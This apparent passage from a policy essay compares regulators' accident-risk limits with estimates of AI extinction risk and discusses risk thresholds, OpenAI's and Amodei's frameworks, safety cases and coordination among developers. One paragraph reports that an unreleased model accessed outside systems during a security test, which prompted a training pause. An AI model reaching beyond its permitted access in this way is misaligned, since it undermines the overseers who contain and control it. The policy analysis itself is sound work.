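Regulators set very different limits. The yearly chance they accept of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations set that limit at 1 in a billion.

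The table converts several limits into a yearly chance that AI kills everyone. It spreads Aaronson's 2% over a century and treats the AI as running every hour of the year, unlike a plane. For the two societal limits, it keeps the expected number of deaths the same, so the limit for 8 billion deaths is 8 million times lower than the limit for 1,000.

| Limit | Original figure | As a yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
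|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2%, once | 1 in 5,000 | 1.6 million |
| British nuclear, upper line | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| American aviation, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 |
| British nuclear, lower line | 1 in a million per plant-year | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British dangerous cargo, 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 80 billion | 0.1 |
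| Swiss tunnels and installations, 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 8 quadrillion | 0.000001 |

The highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of more than a trillion. No regulator meant these figures to cover extinction, and a tunnel has far smaller benefits than an AI that could cure cancer, so the limits in the bottom rows are probably far too strict for AI. The individual limits are too lenient, because they ignore how many people would die at once.

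Making AI "as safe as flying" could mean matching aviation's hourly failure rate or its expected deaths per hour. At the same hourly failure rate, an AI that endangers 8 billion people would cause an expected loss of 70,000 lives a year, more than the 40,000 that the system in the worked example saves. Matching the expected deaths per hour for a plane with 200 people on board would make the limit 40 million times stricter, at roughly 1 in 5 trillion a year.

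Current estimates of the danger look high even by the individual limits. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That falls between the two nuclear limits, a range in which operators must keep reducing the risk. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, spread over a century, is five times the upper limit. But these estimates cover all AI, while the nuclear limits apply to one plant.

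### Where regulators got their numbers

Some regulators set limits by looking at risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving, or by comparing an industry with its rivals. American nuclear regulators, for example, compared nuclear power with coal. But most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, which may be why a limit of 1 in a million per person per year is so common.

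Shipping regulators used something closer to a cost-benefit calculation. They worked out how much revenue aviation companies earn for each death aviation causes, treating revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues warn that this would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. A cure sold at a low price would also earn less than an expensive one, so the method would allow less risk for it even though it might save more lives.

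A limit also needs rules about which dangers to add together. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic gas and the blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. If they had kept the separate limits and added ten more dangers at 30 in a million each, the total permitted risk would have more than quadrupled, even if nobody had decided to raise it.

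### From a risk limit to a test

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to use risk limits, but only as one consideration among several, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They distinguish three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used in training | 10^25 operations, in European law | Choose which models need closer scrutiny |
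| Capability | What a model can do | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Trigger stronger safeguards or a pause |
| Risk | How likely and how severe a harm is | At most a 1 in 10,000 added chance of an attack per year | Help set the capability thresholds |

To get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, a company needs a model of how the harm would happen. Suppose ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack. Each must get through five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, with a 10% chance of success at each. The chance of an attack in a year is then

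10 × 0.1^5 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If an AI model doubles their chance of success at one stage, the yearly risk doubles to 2 in 10,000. If the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000, a model would reach the capability threshold by doubling the chance of success at any one stage. Researchers could test for this by giving volunteers a harmless version of the task, with and without the model's help.

The same example shows why Koessler and colleagues don't want to base the decision on the number alone. If the real chance of success at each stage were 20% instead of 10%, a model that only just passed the test would add 32 times the permitted risk.

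A strict limit also tempts companies to produce low risk estimates. Regulators could check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors. They could also ask different people to assess each stage, so that nobody could adjust the estimates to reach a convenient total. Even so, Koessler and colleagues see a major advantage in setting the limit beforehand, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

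### What the European code and OpenAI require

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by risk or by capability. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to explain how they decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable and to define measurable tiers of risk, but the code does not set a maximum acceptable level.

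OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows the code and a California law. There, systemic risk means severe harm from the most advanced models, whether or not the failure spreads. One example is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That example would not cover a chatbot update that caused thousands of untraceable deaths by delaying treatment, or the gradual route to collapse.

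OpenAI first tests whether a model has reached a new capability tier, then considers whether safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable with a margin for error. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as having done so. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date.

According to its framework, OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the framework doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability or mention weighing benefits when the company accepts a risk. In its 2018 AI principles, by contrast, Google promised to go ahead with risky applications only where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".

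Without a numerical limit, outsiders can't tell whether benefits influence how much risk the company calls acceptable, even if its policy leaves them out. Leaving them out sounds stricter because a possible cure for cancer couldn't then justify extra risk from a model. OpenAI's other main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is equally vague, requiring the company to have "sufficiently minimized" severe risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee.

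OpenAI applied these rules to its model Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a security test. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold triggered stronger safeguards, but the threshold measures what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is.

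The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* calls the rule for resuming work circular. Under OpenAI's policy, development stops until the company has specified safeguards that would "meet a Critical standard", but according to the post, the company never published that standard. The author wants companies to publish their criteria before each decision. This modest demand would help even if the criteria contained no probabilities, because outsiders could at least check whether the company had followed them.

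### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

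Safety cases shift the burden of proof to the developer, as Taleb and colleagues wanted, without demanding near-certainty. Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptably safe. An aircraft engineer can argue that a failure will happen less than once in a billion flight-hours, and a regulator can reject the argument if the evidence only supports a rate of once in a million. An AI company that hasn't set a limit can always argue that its evidence is good enough.

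### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" by choosing well, but does not say how small would be acceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the danger acceptable.

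Amodei is right that p isn't fixed, and Bostrom's model of delay depends on the same idea. But someone must decide when p is low enough, and a company that says only "very small" keeps that decision for itself.

His plan, published in November 2026, would take part of the decision away from companies. A new law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. It would let the government block dangerous training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan sets procedures and limits on the pace of development, but no maximum probability of catastrophe.

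Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Even if that model were certain to end all deaths, a six-week delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. The model will almost certainly prevent far fewer deaths, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

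David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. Sacks had already dismissed the fears as "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and left responsibility for safety with the developers. He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had renewed calls for reform, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

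The charge is plausible because Anthropic is ahead, and it would keep its lead if every company had to slow down equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point from the opposite political direction. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

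Parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued. A company seeking protection would usually want the opposite. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had welcomed his September essay.

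Sacks's own position still has the conflict of interest, because if safety is up to developers, the companies that profit from a model also decide how much danger it may pose to everyone else. Applying the expensive rules only to models above a capability threshold would protect better against regulatory capture, since a small company with an ordinary medical tool would be exempt.

### What the public accepts

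In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. This is good evidence that many people want more caution, but it doesn't show what risk they would tolerate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 30% could give the same answer.

The survey by Coleman and colleagues came closer. It found that Americans would make preventing extinction the highest priority once the chance of it reached 30%, but this doesn't show that they would tolerate a lower risk. People can consider a 5% chance of extinction intolerable and still think that something else deserves attention first.

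In a discussion on Häggström's blog, one reader said they would accept a 1% risk of extinction for the benefits of superintelligence and would seriously consider 20%. Someone who replied doubted that ordinary people would agree and said they should at least be asked. Two people's opinions don't show what the public would accept, but researchers could find out by asking.

A useful survey would have to describe both the benefit and the danger. It might ask people whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of everyone dying in exchange for AI halving death rates, then change the numbers until they refused. The answers would probably depend heavily on the wording, as they did for Coleman and colleagues. A smaller group that heard evidence from both sides and had time to discuss it might give more stable answers.

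### Who should choose?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set a limit, because doing so requires moral judgements about the value of a life, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. A company's engineers may know most about how a model could fail, but that doesn't give them special authority on these moral questions. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals, and an AI regulator could do the same.

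Dividing the work this way would also make mistakes easier to find. If a company estimated the risk, independent experts checked the estimate and a public body set the limit, people could see whether a dangerous release had resulted from a bad estimate or a lax limit. At present, a company can both estimate the risk and set the limit, and publish only its conclusion.

Companies are asking for some outside rules. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. It also supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Capability rules are easier to enforce than a limit on the probability of harm, but their thresholds may be far too strict or far too loose unless a regulator chooses them with some level of risk in mind.

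### One limit, many developers

Because risks accumulate, a limit on each model's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If ten developers each released five models a year, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of collapse, the total risk would be about 1 in 200 a year, even if every developer obeyed the limit.

A regulator could instead divide a fixed total of risk among developers. Every new developer would then reduce the others' shares, and established companies could cite that as a reason to keep newcomers out. A developer might also combine several risky changes into one release to use less of its allowance. The regulator would therefore need to judge how much each release adds to the total, including dangers it shares with other models.

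Measuring only the danger that each model adds can miss the risk that companies create together. Two companies might have equally capable models, either of which would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 in 1,000. If each expects the other to release its model, each will conclude that its own release adds almost nothing, because attackers could use the rival's model anyway. Both then release, and the risk rises by at least 1 in 1,000, although neither company reports an increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models in this way could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

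For one of its biological and chemical tiers, OpenAI's framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's careless release can't make OpenAI's next model look harmless by comparison. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. If dangerous help were already freely available everywhere, holding back one more model would deprive users of its benefits and protect almost nobody.

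OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

An agreement among American companies would not cover developers in other countries. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. The restrictions might give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but they could also make China less willing to agree to a common limit.
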